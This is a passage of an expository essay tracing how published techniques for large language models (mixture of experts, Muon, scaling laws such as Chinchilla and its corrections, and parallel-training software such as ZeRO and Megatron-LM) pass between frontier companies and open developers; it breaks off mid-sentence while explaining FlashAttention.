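DeepSeekMoE, which DeepSeek published in January 2024, split the experts into smaller ones and used more of them for each token. A router that picks 2 of 16 experts has 120 possible combinations. If each expert is a quarter of the size and the router picks 8 of 64, the computation stays the same but there are about 4.4 billion combinations. DeepSeek also sent every token through a few shared experts, so the others would not each have to learn common knowledge.

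DeepSeek later replaced most of the penalty with a correction for each expert, which rises when the expert gets too few tokens and falls when it gets too many. The correction affects only which experts the router picks, and their outputs still get the original weights. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model with 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them, about 3%, for each token.

### QK-norm, multi-token prediction and Muon

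In large models, some attention scores can grow so large that training becomes unstable. QK-norm prevents this by normalizing the queries and keys before multiplying them, so the score becomes Norm(q) · Norm(k) / √d. Alex Henry and colleagues at Cyndx, a small American company, proposed a version in 2020. In 2023 Google used it to stabilize an image model with 22 billion parameters.

Multi-token prediction trains the model to predict tokens further ahead as well as the next one:

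total loss = next-token loss + λ × loss on later tokens,

where λ sets how much the later tokens count. Fabian Gloeckle and colleagues at Meta published the version that DeepSeek adapted in 2024, though Microsoft researchers had tried a similar idea in 2020. The model gets more to learn from each text. The extra predictions can also speed up writing, because the main model can check several guessed tokens in one pass, which is faster than producing them one by one.

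Muon is an optimizer, an algorithm that updates the parameters after each batch of text. AdamW, the usual choice, sets the step size separately for each parameter, while Muon updates a whole matrix at a time. It combines recent gradients, which indicate how to change the parameters to reduce the loss, into a matrix M. Like any matrix, M can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain directions and Σ contains their strengths. Muon drops Σ and uses UVᵀ as the update, so that a few strong directions don't dominate the others.

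Calculating U and V exactly would take too long, so Muon approximates the result by repeating

M ← aM + b(MMᵀ)M + c(MMᵀ)²M.

Each round turns every strength s into a·s + b·s³ + c·s⁵, and suitable values of a, b and c push all the strengths towards 1. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using one set of values for eight rounds to get close quickly, then another for two rounds. The second set is (2, −1.5, 0.5), which leaves a strength of 1 unchanged.

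Keller Jordan and several collaborators released Muon in 2024 as code and a blog post. Moonshot adapted it for large language models in 2025, but attention scores exploded when it trained Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model. QK-norm can limit these scores, but it is hard to combine with latent attention, which avoids calculating full keys when generating text. *Read on Kimi-K2* (jianyuh, 2025) explains that Moonshot instead shrinks the matrices that produce queries and keys whenever an update makes the scores too large.

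### Who published what

| Part | Published by | Kind of group | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Google | Frontier company | 2017 |
| Pre-normalization | OpenAI, which made it standard with GPT-2 | Frontier company | 2019 |
| RMSNorm | Edinburgh and Zurich | Universities | 2019 |
| Multi-query attention | Google | Frontier company | 2019 |
| SwiGLU | Google | Frontier company | 2020 |
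| QK-norm | Cyndx | Small American company | 2020 |
| RoPE | Zhuiyi Technology | Chinese company | 2021 |
| Grouped-query attention | Google | Frontier company | 2023 |
| DeepSeekMoE | DeepSeek | Chinese developer | 2024 |
| Multi-head latent attention | DeepSeek | Chinese developer | 2024 |
| Multi-token prediction | Meta | Open-weight developer | 2024 |
| Muon | Jordan and collaborators | Informal group | 2024 |

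Google and OpenAI published five of these twelve parts, the last in 2023. All four parts from 2024 came from other groups. That fits the growing secrecy of the leading companies, but it does not show that they stopped inventing. The table can include only parts that open developers know about, so it would omit any improvement that Google kept for its own models.

### Where the parts of LLaMA came from

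Meta released LLaMA, its first widely used family of language models, in February 2023. In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) list three main changes to the 2017 transformer. For each change, they name the inventors and an earlier model that inspired its use in LLaMA.

For LLaMA, Meta took pre-normalization from GPT-3 and used Zhang and Sennrich's RMSNorm for rescaling. It took SwiGLU from Google's PaLM and credited Shazeer with inventing it. It credited RoPE to Su and colleagues at a Chinese company, and named GPT-Neo, a family of models from the volunteer group EleutherAI, as the inspiration for using it. The optimizer was AdamW, from the University of Freiburg.

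None of these parts was new, and Meta didn't claim they were. Even its adjustment to SwiGLU only kept the number of parameters the same. SwiGLU needs three matrices where the old feed-forward network had two, so Touvron and colleagues made that network's middle layer two-thirds as wide.

The models Meta named suggest that published papers also help followers by showing which methods work at large scale. An inventor's paper usually tests an idea on a fairly small model, while PaLM had 540 billion parameters. When Google reported that it had trained PaLM with SwiGLU, Meta learned that SwiGLU worked at a scale where a failed experiment is very expensive.

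Meta's own contribution was to assemble 1.4 trillion tokens of publicly available text and train its smaller models for much longer than was usual. The largest model, with 65 billion parameters, took about 21 days to train on 2,048 Nvidia chips. Meta also published the settings for all four model sizes, including the number of layers and heads, the learning rates and the batch size. TinyLlama's developers then copied LLaMA's use of RMSNorm, SwiGLU and RoPE, which Meta had taken from others' work.

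### Where the parts of DeepSeek-V4 came from

DeepSeek-V4 has many more parts than LLaMA. DeepSeek cites sources for those it borrowed:

| Part of DeepSeek-V4 | Source that DeepSeek cites | What DeepSeek changed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall design | Google's transformer | Attention, residual path and feed-forward networks, as described below |
| Experts | Its own DeepSeekMoE | A new scoring function. In the first few layers, a fixed rule assigns tokens to experts, an idea from Facebook researchers |
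| Multi-token prediction | Meta and earlier work | Nothing since DeepSeek-V3 |
| Shared keys and values | Google's multi-query attention | One vector serves as both key and value |
| Positions | RoPE | Rotates only the last 64 entries of each vector |
| Attention sink | Academic work and OpenAI | Little |
| Residual path | ByteDance's hyper-connections | A constraint that keeps training stable |
| Optimizer | Muon, with Moonshot's adjustments | Two sets of values in the approximation |

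Softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to one, so even when no token is useful, the weight must go somewhere, often to the first token. An attention sink, an extra learned term in the softmax denominator, lets the weights add up to less than one. OpenAI used this in gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in 2025. A frontier company can therefore pass on a technique by releasing weaker models, even if it withholds the design of its best ones.

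Hyper-connections replace the single residual path with several parallel ones:

X(l+1) = B X(l) + C F(A X(l)).

X(l) holds the parallel paths before layer l, and F is the layer. A mixes the paths into one input, C distributes the output among them, and B mixes the paths with each other. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when it stacked many such layers, because repeated multiplication by B can make the numbers explode. It therefore restricted B to non-negative matrices in which each row and each column adds up to one. Such a matrix can't increase the overall size of the vectors, and neither can a product of many of them. DeepSeek approximates this condition by rescaling the columns and rows in turn, 20 times.

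The largest new part is the attention system, which replaces latent attention. DeepSeek alternates between two kinds of layer. Compressed Sparse Attention combines each group of neighbouring tokens into a single cache entry, using weights the model calculates. A small scoring network then selects the entries most relevant to the current token, and the model skips the rest. Heavily Compressed Attention merges much larger groups, which leaves so few entries that the model can use them all. Both kinds of layer also use the most recent tokens in uncompressed form, since these usually matter most for the next word.

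DeepSeek calculates that, with a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% as much computation per token and 10% as much cache as its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2. It also calculates that the cache is about 2% of the size needed by a common form of grouped-query attention. Others can check these figures because the weights and a working implementation are public.

Many of V4's new parts modify older methods. Compressed Sparse Attention builds on DeepSeek's sparse attention from 2025, and the constrained residual path builds on ByteDance's hyper-connections. If ByteDance had not published hyper-connections, DeepSeek would have had no use for the constraint, although it might have found another way to improve the residual path.

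### How parts pass between open developers

Moonshot's Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model released in July 2026, combines work from several competitors. In its announcement, Kimi (2026), Moonshot presents two main components of its own. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) summarizes earlier text in a fixed-size store, much as a recurrent network does. Attention Residuals let a layer draw selectively on earlier ones. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), 69 of K3's 93 layers use KDA, so only the other 24 need a cache that grows with the text.

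Those 24 layers combine DeepSeek's latent attention with a gate from researchers at Alibaba. The gate multiplies a head's output by a number the model calculates, so the model can turn off a head that has nothing useful to add. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that in the original experiments the gate reduced the share of attention going to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka writes in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that K3's version of mixture of experts is essentially the one in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. He also notes that K3 doesn't use RoPE or any other position embedding, though this part had seemed standard.

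In November 2026 Moonshot released K3.1 Pro. It replaced latent attention in the 24 layers with a gated form of DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which selects up to 2,048 earlier positions for each token. Latent attention is an older DeepSeek design, which DeepSeek had already stopped using in V4.

DeepSeek has in turn adopted the Muon optimizer with Moonshot's adjustments, and in V4.1-Flash it applied Muon to each attention head separately. It observed that this worked better, and cited Kimi K3 and GLM-5, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, as further evidence. A company considering such a change can thus look at results from two competitors' large training runs as well as its own. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash combines Moonshot's KDA with DeepSeek's attention and constrained residual path.

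It is harder to tell how much each part helps. Moonshot claims that K3 turns compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, but it changed the architecture, the data and the training recipe together. A better test is to swap one part and leave the rest alone. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports such a test in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters. KDA replaced Gated DeltaNet, a similar design that Alibaba had used in Qwen3-Next. The loss fell by about 0.02 and mathematics scores rose by roughly 2 to 6 percentage points, so AliceAI's developers adopted KDA. This is useful evidence from a developer that did not invent KDA, though the gain could differ in a model the size of K3.

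Followers also copy model dimensions. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models, three of which take their number of layers, width and arrangement of attention heads from Alibaba's Qwen3. Alibaba had already used these values successfully, so the developers didn't have to search for good ones. They added three parts of their own, including a new form of attention, and published those as well.

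## Scaling laws and compute-optimal training

A follower who copied a transformer's design still had to decide how many parameters to give it and how many tokens to train it on. Few developers can afford to train their largest model twice, so a bad choice is expensive. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) explains that comparing every option at the intended size costs too much, so developers compare small models and extrapolate. They can extrapolate with a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its parameter count, training tokens or compute. Researchers get the formula by fitting a curve to many small training runs.

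Experimenting with small models saves a lot of compute. DeepMind estimated that the best model for a compute budget of 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP has 1 billion parameters. Training forty such models takes less than 1% of the compute DeepMind used to train Gopher, its 280-billion-parameter model. When a company publishes its scaling law, followers can also skip some of the small runs and see which ones are worth repeating.

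### OpenAI's power laws

Researchers at Baidu had already reported in 2017 that the error of deep-learning systems falls predictably with scale. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, described that work as perhaps the closest to their own. At OpenAI, they trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They found that when only one resource was scarce, the loss L followed a simple rule:

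L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

N is the number of parameters, excluding the embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors. D is the number of tokens, and C is compute in units of 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. The loss follows a power law in each, so every doubling of a given quantity multiplies the loss by the same factor. Doubling the parameters multiplies it by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. Ten times as much compute, if allocated well, lowers the loss by about 11%.

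The model's shape had little effect on its loss. A very wide model with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrower model with 48 layers and the same number of parameters. Followers could therefore choose a reasonable shape and use their experiments to test other things.

The advice on dividing a budget had the most influence. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size and amount of text grow as

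N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27.

A developer with ten times the compute should therefore train a model about 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text. Model size should grow faster than data even though, in the separate laws, the loss falls faster with data than with parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a larger model needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss. OpenAI's researchers wrote that "big models may be more important than big data" and concluded that it was best to train a very large model and stop long before it had finished improving.

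"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also noted that its laws must eventually break down. At roughly a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, the compute law predicted a lower loss than the data law allowed for that much text. The paper warned that these parameter and token counts could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

Other developers followed the advice. OpenAI trained GPT-3's 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. AI21, an Israeli company, used the same number of tokens for Jurassic-1, which had 178 billion parameters, and DeepMind did the same for Gopher. Microsoft and Nvidia trained a model with 530 billion parameters on only 270 billion tokens.

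### Chinchilla's three methods

DeepMind checked the rule with more and larger runs in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022). The team trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They used three methods to estimate the best division of compute between model size and training data.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) describes three ways to estimate the best model size for a given compute budget. The first involved training each model size for four different lengths of time, then finding which run had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 compute budgets.

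For the second approach, they fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and trained models of different sizes at each one. A model that is too small can't make full use of its training text, while one that is too large uses up the budget before it has trained on enough text. As model size increases, the loss therefore falls and then rises. They fitted a parabola to the losses at each budget and took its lowest point as the best model size.

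For the third, they fitted one formula to the final losses of all the runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that would remain even with a perfect model, because nobody can predict text completely. The second term is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on a limited amount of text. To find the best division of a budget C, one uses the approximation C = 6ND, replaces D with C/(6N) and looks for the N at which the loss stops falling. That happens when

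αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

Solving for N and D gives N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β)). If α and β are about equal, N and D should both grow roughly with the square root of compute.

| Estimate | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for tokens |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2020 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| DeepMind, best point on each training curve | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| DeepMind, fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| DeepMind, fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.54 |

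DeepMind estimated that a developer with ten times the compute should use roughly three times the parameters and three times the training tokens. Its estimates implied that the largest models at the time were far too big for their compute budgets.

DeepMind tested its compute-optimal scaling prediction by training the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as Gopher, which had four times the parameters and about a fifth of the text. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in 4. On BIG-bench, another set of tasks, it averaged 65.1% to Gopher's 54.4%. It also took about a quarter as much memory and computation to run as Gopher.

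The comparison was imperfect because DeepMind also changed the optimizer, the proportions of the training data and, slightly, the tokenizer. Chinchilla was also trained on more text, so it was more likely to have seen some of the test material. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that they had only two comparable runs at that scale. Still, gains this large and consistent are hard to attribute to a different optimizer, and Hoffmann and colleagues had predicted them from the small runs.

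### Dividing a budget

A developer can do the main calculation on a pocket calculator. The 6 in C = 6ND comes from about two operations per parameter and token to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Chinchilla used 20 tokens per parameter, so D = 20N and

C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N².

Gopher's budget was 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP. Dividing by 120 and taking the square root gives N ≈ 69 billion parameters, and 20 times that is about 1.4 trillion tokens.

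| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

For GPT-3's compute budget of 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, the same rule gives about 51 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, so GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was more than three times too large. DeepMind estimated that a model of that size would suit a budget of 3.85 × 10^24 FLOP, twelve times what OpenAI used.

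### Why OpenAI's law was wrong

DeepMind blamed OpenAI's learning rate schedule. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and developers usually lower it gradually during training. OpenAI had planned that decline for a run of about 130 billion tokens, but judged shorter runs by losses measured much earlier in the run, when the rate was still high. DeepMind argued that this understated how well short runs could perform.

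Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, found that this explained little. They began by imitating OpenAI's set-up and then corrected it in stages, with more than 900 training runs in all. On one of their two datasets, the exponent for model size changed as follows:

| Set-up | Exponent |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's choices | 0.84 |
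| Counting the computation in the last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warmup for smaller models | 0.60 |
| Also matching the decline in learning rate to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimizer and batch size for each model instead, with no decline | 0.50 |

The starting point of 0.84 is close to the 0.88 that OpenAI measured before adjusting for batch size, which lowered its figure to 0.73. Leaving out the last layer, which produces the probabilities, distorted the trend because that layer accounts for little of the computation in a large model but most of it in a tiny one.

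Warmup is a period at the start of training when the learning rate rises slowly to its full value. OpenAI used a warmup of about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, which was too long for the small ones. The small models had to be trained on extra text to finish it, so they seemed to need a lot of data, and the amount needed seemed to grow slowly with model size.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the discrepancy to OpenAI's decision to leave embeddings out of its parameter counts while working with small models. They simulated training curves from DeepMind's formula, counted parameters as OpenAI had, and got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five tiny models, which gave an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without embeddings. The two papers differ on how much warmup and tuning mattered, but both found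 a counting problem and neither found much support for DeepMind's explanation.

OpenAI had described its settings well enough for outsiders to find the problem. Porian and colleagues, who worked mainly at universities, found it using models of at most 901 million parameters. But publication had also spread the mistake, and several companies spent large budgets on oversized models before DeepMind corrected it.

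### The error in DeepMind's third method

DeepMind's paper also contained an error. The formula from its third method implied that a model of Chinchilla's size needed about 70 tokens per parameter, but DeepMind had used 20, which the other two methods supported. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute, tried to repeat the fit. They didn't have DeepMind's data, so they recovered 240 usable points from a published graph, where each dot's position showed a model's size and compute and its colour showed the loss.

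| Constant | DeepMind | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |

The new constants fitted the points better and implied about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods. DeepMind's uncertainty range for the model-size exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, was also implausibly narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

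One of DeepMind's lead authors confirmed that the problem came from averaging the errors of the fit over all the points instead of adding them up. The resulting numbers were so small that the fitting program stopped before it reached the best answer. Rounding made the problem worse, because DeepMind's text gave β as 0.28, while a comment in the paper's source file had 0.2849. With 100 billion tokens, that difference alone changes the data penalty by about 13%.

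Chinchilla was unaffected because DeepMind had also used the other methods to size it. But the error could have misled anyone who relied on the printed formula, and other researchers had been using its constants. It was possible to refit and correct the formula only because DeepMind had published a detailed graph, not just the advice to use 20 tokens per parameter.

The corrected formula also suggests that Gopher lacked data. Its model-size penalty is 0.050 and its data penalty is 0.132, while Chinchilla's are 0.081 and 0.075. Chinchilla's lower data penalty more than offsets its higher size penalty, giving it a total loss of 1.974 against Gopher's 2.000. At this scale, achieving that 0.026 reduction any other way takes a lot of extra compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that DeepMind's rule reduces the compute needed for a given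 loss by a factor of two to four in frontier models.

For runs of 10^26 FLOP or more, Epoch AI's fit is consistent with compute-optimal ratios from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. The formula may also need to change. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a version that includes DeepMind's as a special case. On one large collection of runs, its error for model sizes outside the fitted range was about a third of the original formula's.

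### LLaMA and the cost of running a model

Meta used DeepMind's law for LLaMA but deliberately departed from it. The law minimizes the cost of training, but a company that serves a model to many users may spend more on running it than on training it. Touvron and colleagues argued that a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper in the end. By their reading, DeepMind recommended training a 10-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, but they found that a 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after 1 trillion.

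Meta trained its two smaller LLaMA models on 1 trillion tokens each and its two larger ones on 1.4 trillion each. The smallest was trained on about 149 tokens per parameter, more than seven times Chinchilla's ratio, and the largest on 21. The second smallest, LLaMA-13B, beat GPT-3 on most tests with about a quarter of the training compute and less than a tenth of the parameters.

Meta used about 4 × 10^22 FLOP to train its smallest model. The same compute could have trained a model with 18 billion parameters on about 370 billion tokens. According to the formula with Epoch AI's constants, the larger model's loss would have been only about 0.02 lower, and it would have needed 2.7 times as much computation to generate each token. Epoch AI's constants come from DeepMind's data, so the result is approximate for Meta's models.

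This choice especially suits open-weight developers, because people who download a model have to run it on their own hardware. LLaMA-13B could run on a single chip. *TinyLlama* went much further and trained a model of about a billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens.

### Followers' own laws

The constants in a scaling law depend on the training text and on how the developer splits it into tokens. Kaplan and colleagues warned that theirs had no fundamental meaning. Followers with other data therefore benefited more from the procedure for fitting the constants than from the published values, and the larger followers repeated the procedure themselves.

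DeepSeek did this for its first general language model. According to *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023), it ran experiments at eight budgets from 10^17 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP, with ten combinations of model size and data at each. It found exponents of 0.524 for the model and 0.476 for data, close to DeepMind's equal split. DeepSeek also published laws for two settings that the earlier papers had left mostly to other work:

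batch size = 0.2920 × C^0.3271

learning rate = 0.3118 × C^−0.1250

DeepSeek found that with ten times the compute, the batch should be about twice as large and the learning rate a quarter lower. Porian and colleagues used DeepSeek's approach to tuning and got roughly similar results. DeepSeek had followed DeepMind's work, and Porian and colleagues then used DeepSeek's paper to help work out why DeepMind and OpenAI had arrived at different scaling laws.

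*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) gives the fullest account of sizing a very large open model. Meta used DeepMind's second method, training models of up to 16 billion parameters at fixed budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP. It extrapolated the results to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, 3,800 times the largest test budget. The fitted law put the optimum at 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or about 41 tokens per parameter, twice Chinchilla's ratio. Meta built the model with 405 billion parameters. It also found that the curves of loss against model size become flatter near their minimum as budgets grow, so a moderate error in model size raises the loss less in a large run.

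Readers can't simply reuse Meta's law, D = 0.29 × C^0.53, as published. With these rounded constants, it gives only about 10 trillion tokens at Meta's budget. Rounding can change the result a great deal over such a long extrapolation.

Meta extended the method to predict test scores as well. It first related compute to the probability that a model gives to the correct answers, then related that probability to the share of questions the model gets right. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, this only slightly underestimated the final model's score. A follower that can do this knows roughly how well its model will perform before committing to the full training run.

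More recent open work applies the procedure to newer designs. *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity* (2026) gives scaling laws for the learning rate and batch size of models that use anywhere from all of their parameters to one in 32 for each token. Its experiments span six model sizes and combine DeepSeek's latent attention with the Muon optimizer, so the laws are useful to developers who have adopted those components. The researchers left one configuration out of the fit to test the laws' predictions.

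### What the first laws left out

Neither OpenAI's nor DeepMind's formula has a term for data quality. DeepMind repeated its second method on a public web dataset and on computer code, and again found that model size and data should grow together. It suspected that more data helps only if the data is good, but did not measure this. Besiroglu and colleagues report that DeepSeek later found that the best ratio of tokens to parameters depends on data quality, and is lower for better data.

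Meta handled data quality by experiment. It trained several small models on each candidate data mixture, used them to predict how a large model would perform on it, and checked the most promising mixture with a larger run. It settled on about 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. Followers can copy these proportions but not Meta's documents, and the results for one mixture don't provide a general law for data quality.

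DeepMind also assumed that a developer never runs out of new text. By its estimates, a model with 10 trillion parameters would need 216 trillion tokens. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) studies models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters that read the same text up to 16 times. Repetition makes it riskier to extrapolate from small models. In the experiments of *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, the best number of passes through the text changed with model size, so the best setting for small models could be worse than others for larger ones.

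Chinchilla was a dense model. A 2022 scaling law for mixture-of-experts models related loss to model size and the number of experts, but its developers trained every model on the same number of tokens, which Hoffmann and colleagues thought might understate the benefits of the design. Researchers have since published other laws for these models, including one from 2025 based on the ratio of total parameters to those used for each token. *Spend Less, Fit Better* (2026) includes the 2025 law in its tests, along with laws for vocabulary size and limited data.

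Reinforcement learning needs a different kind of scaling law because it trains a model to earn a reward, and loss on ordinary text is a poor predictor of how well the model does this. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues at Meta and several universities proposed one in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). They fitted S-shaped curves, in which performance rises with compute and then levels off at a ceiling that depends on the training recipe.

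## Software for training across thousands of chips

After choosing a model's size, a developer has to fit the model into the memory of its chips. Training takes far more memory than storing the finished model. Rajbhandari and colleagues calculate how much memory training needs with Adam, a common optimizer, in mixed precision. In mixed precision, the chips do most calculations with 16-bit numbers but keep 32-bit copies of values that need more accuracy.

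| Stored for each parameter | Bytes |
|---|---|
| The parameter, in 16 bits | 2 |
| Its gradient, in 16 bits | 2 |
| A 32-bit copy of the parameter | 4 |
| Running average of the gradient | 4 |
| Running average of the squared gradient | 4 |
| Total | 16 |

GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters take up 3 gigabytes of memory, but training them takes at least 24. The chips also have to store activations, the intermediate results they later use to calculate gradients. For a batch of 32 texts of about 1,000 tokens each, these take another 60 gigabytes. Developers can cut this to about 8 by storing only some activations and recomputing the others, which adds about a third to the computation. GPT-3 would need 2.8 terabytes before activations, enough to fill 35 chips with 80 gigabytes each.

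### ZeRO and the duplicate copies

The simplest way to use many chips is data parallelism. Every chip holds a full copy of the model and processes different texts. The chips then average their gradients and all make the same update. This works well for small models, but 64 chips store 64 copies of the same 16 bytes per parameter.

Microsoft's ZeRO makes each chip responsible for only a share of these values. The method has three stages, each of which splits up another kind of value. Its developers give the example of a model with 7.5 billion parameters on 64 chips. In the table, N is the number of chips and P is the number of parameters.

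| What the chips divide among themselves | Bytes per parameter on each chip | Memory per chip | Numbers each chip exchanges per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 120 GB | 2P |
| Optimizer values (stage 1) | 4 + 12/N | 31.4 GB | 2P |
| Optimizer values and gradients (stage 2) | 2 + 14/N | 16.6 GB | 2P |
| Optimizer values, gradients and parameters (stage 3) | 16/N | 1.9 GB | 3P |

Stages 1 and 2 of ZeRO save memory without adding communication. In ordinary data parallelism, each chip collects and averages one share of the gradients, then sends the averages to the other chips. Each of these two steps moves P numbers, where P is the number of parameters. With ZeRO, each chip uses its averaged gradients to update its own share of the parameters, then sends out the new parameters instead of the gradients.

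Stage 3 requires 50% more communication because each chip no longer stores the whole model. The chip must fetch each layer's parameters when it makes predictions and again when it calculates gradients, discarding them after each use.

With all three stages, a trillion-parameter model would need only 16 gigabytes of memory on each of 1,024 chips. But Rajbhandari and colleagues expected that training one on the hardware of the time could take more than a year, so they first built the parts needed for models of about 100 billion parameters and left stage 3 for later. Microsoft used ZeRO to train Turing-NLG, which had 17 billion parameters and was then the largest published language model.

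### Splitting a layer across chips

Nvidia's Megatron-LM divides the calculations inside each layer, a method known as tensor parallelism. The feed-forward network calculates f(XA)B, where X is its input, A and B are its two matrices and f is its nonlinear function. For two chips, Shoeybi and colleagues split A into columns and B into rows:

f(XA)B = f(XA₁)B₁ + f(XA₂)B₂.

Each chip calculates one of the two terms independently, and the chips add their results at the end. Splitting A into rows would have left each chip with only part of every sum. The chips would have had to exchange results before applying f, because f(a + b) is generally not f(a) + f(b). Attention is easier to divide because its heads are already independent, so each chip can take some of them.

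A layer needs two such exchanges to make predictions and two more to calculate gradients. Shoeybi and colleagues trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters on 512 chips, splitting each layer across eight chips. The chips ran at 76% of the speed they would have reached with no losses from working together.

The chips need fast connections because they can't continue until the exchanges finish. Chips inside one server have such connections, but the links between servers are slower. When Rajbhandari and colleagues used Megatron-LM to spread a 40-billion-parameter model over two servers, the chips ran at less than 5% of their maximum speed.

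### Pipelines and their idle time

Pipeline parallelism gives each chip, or group of chips, a different set of layers. The chips with the first layers pass their output to the chips with the next ones, which requires much less communication than splitting every layer across chips. However, the last chips are idle until the first results reach them, and the first chips are idle at the end of the batch while gradients travel back.

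To reduce this waiting, developers divide each batch into microbatches and feed them in one after another. With p stages in the pipeline and m microbatches,

idle time / working time = (p − 1) / m.

With eight pipeline stages and eight microbatches, the ratio of idle time to computing time is 7/8, so the chips are idle for nearly half of the total time. With 64 microbatches, the ratio falls to 7/64, or about 11%. In GPipe, an early system from Google, the chips had to keep activations for all the microbatches at once. A later schedule made each chip alternate between forward and backward passes, so it had to keep activations for no more microbatches than there were stages.

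*Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) reduced the idle time further by giving each chip several separate groups of layers, such as layers 1, 2, 9 and 10 instead of 1 to 4. With v groups per chip, the idle time falls by a factor of v, but communication between stages grows by the same factor.

Their larger contribution was to show how to combine the three kinds of parallelism. Poor combinations could halve the speed, so they advised developers to split each layer only among the chips inside a server, usually eight, use a pipeline to connect servers, and run copies of the whole arrangement on the remaining chips. For a trillion-parameter model, they split each layer 8 ways, used 64 pipeline stages and ran 6 copies, for 3,072 chips in total. Each chip averaged 163 trillion operations a second, 52% of its maximum,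 and the chips together reached 502 petaFLOP per second.

The same work gives a formula for how long training takes:

time ≈ 8 × tokens × parameters / (chips × speed per chip).

Training usually takes 6 operations per parameter for each token, but recomputing activations repeats the forward pass and raises this to 8. At that rate, training GPT-3's 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens would take 34 days on 1,024 Nvidia A100 chips, each running at 140 trillion operations a second. A single V100, the previous generation of chip, would have taken about 288 years.

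Nvidia also compared its combination of methods with ZeRO's stage 3 on a model of GPT-3's size. On 384 chips, Nvidia's combination reached 153 trillion operations a second per chip and ZeRO reached 144. On 1,536 chips, Nvidia's speed fell to 141 and ZeRO's to 44. But Narayanan and colleagues tested ZeRO without splitting layers, and they acknowledged that combining it with layer splitting might improve its performance. Many followers used ZeRO's stage 1 alongside Nvidia's methods.

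### FlashAttention

Faster software for a single chip helps too. An A100 has 40 or 80 gigabytes of main memory and, next to its processors, small memories that are roughly ten times as fast. Ordinary attention computes a score for every pair of tokens, writes the scores to main memory and then reads them back. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by loading the queries, keys and values into the fast memory in small blocks and finishing each block's calculations there.

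Softmax makes this difficult because its denominator depends on all the scores in a row. FlashAttention solves the problem by keeping the largest score so far, m, and the sum ℓ of e^(score − m). After a new block with its own m′ and ℓ′, it updates them:

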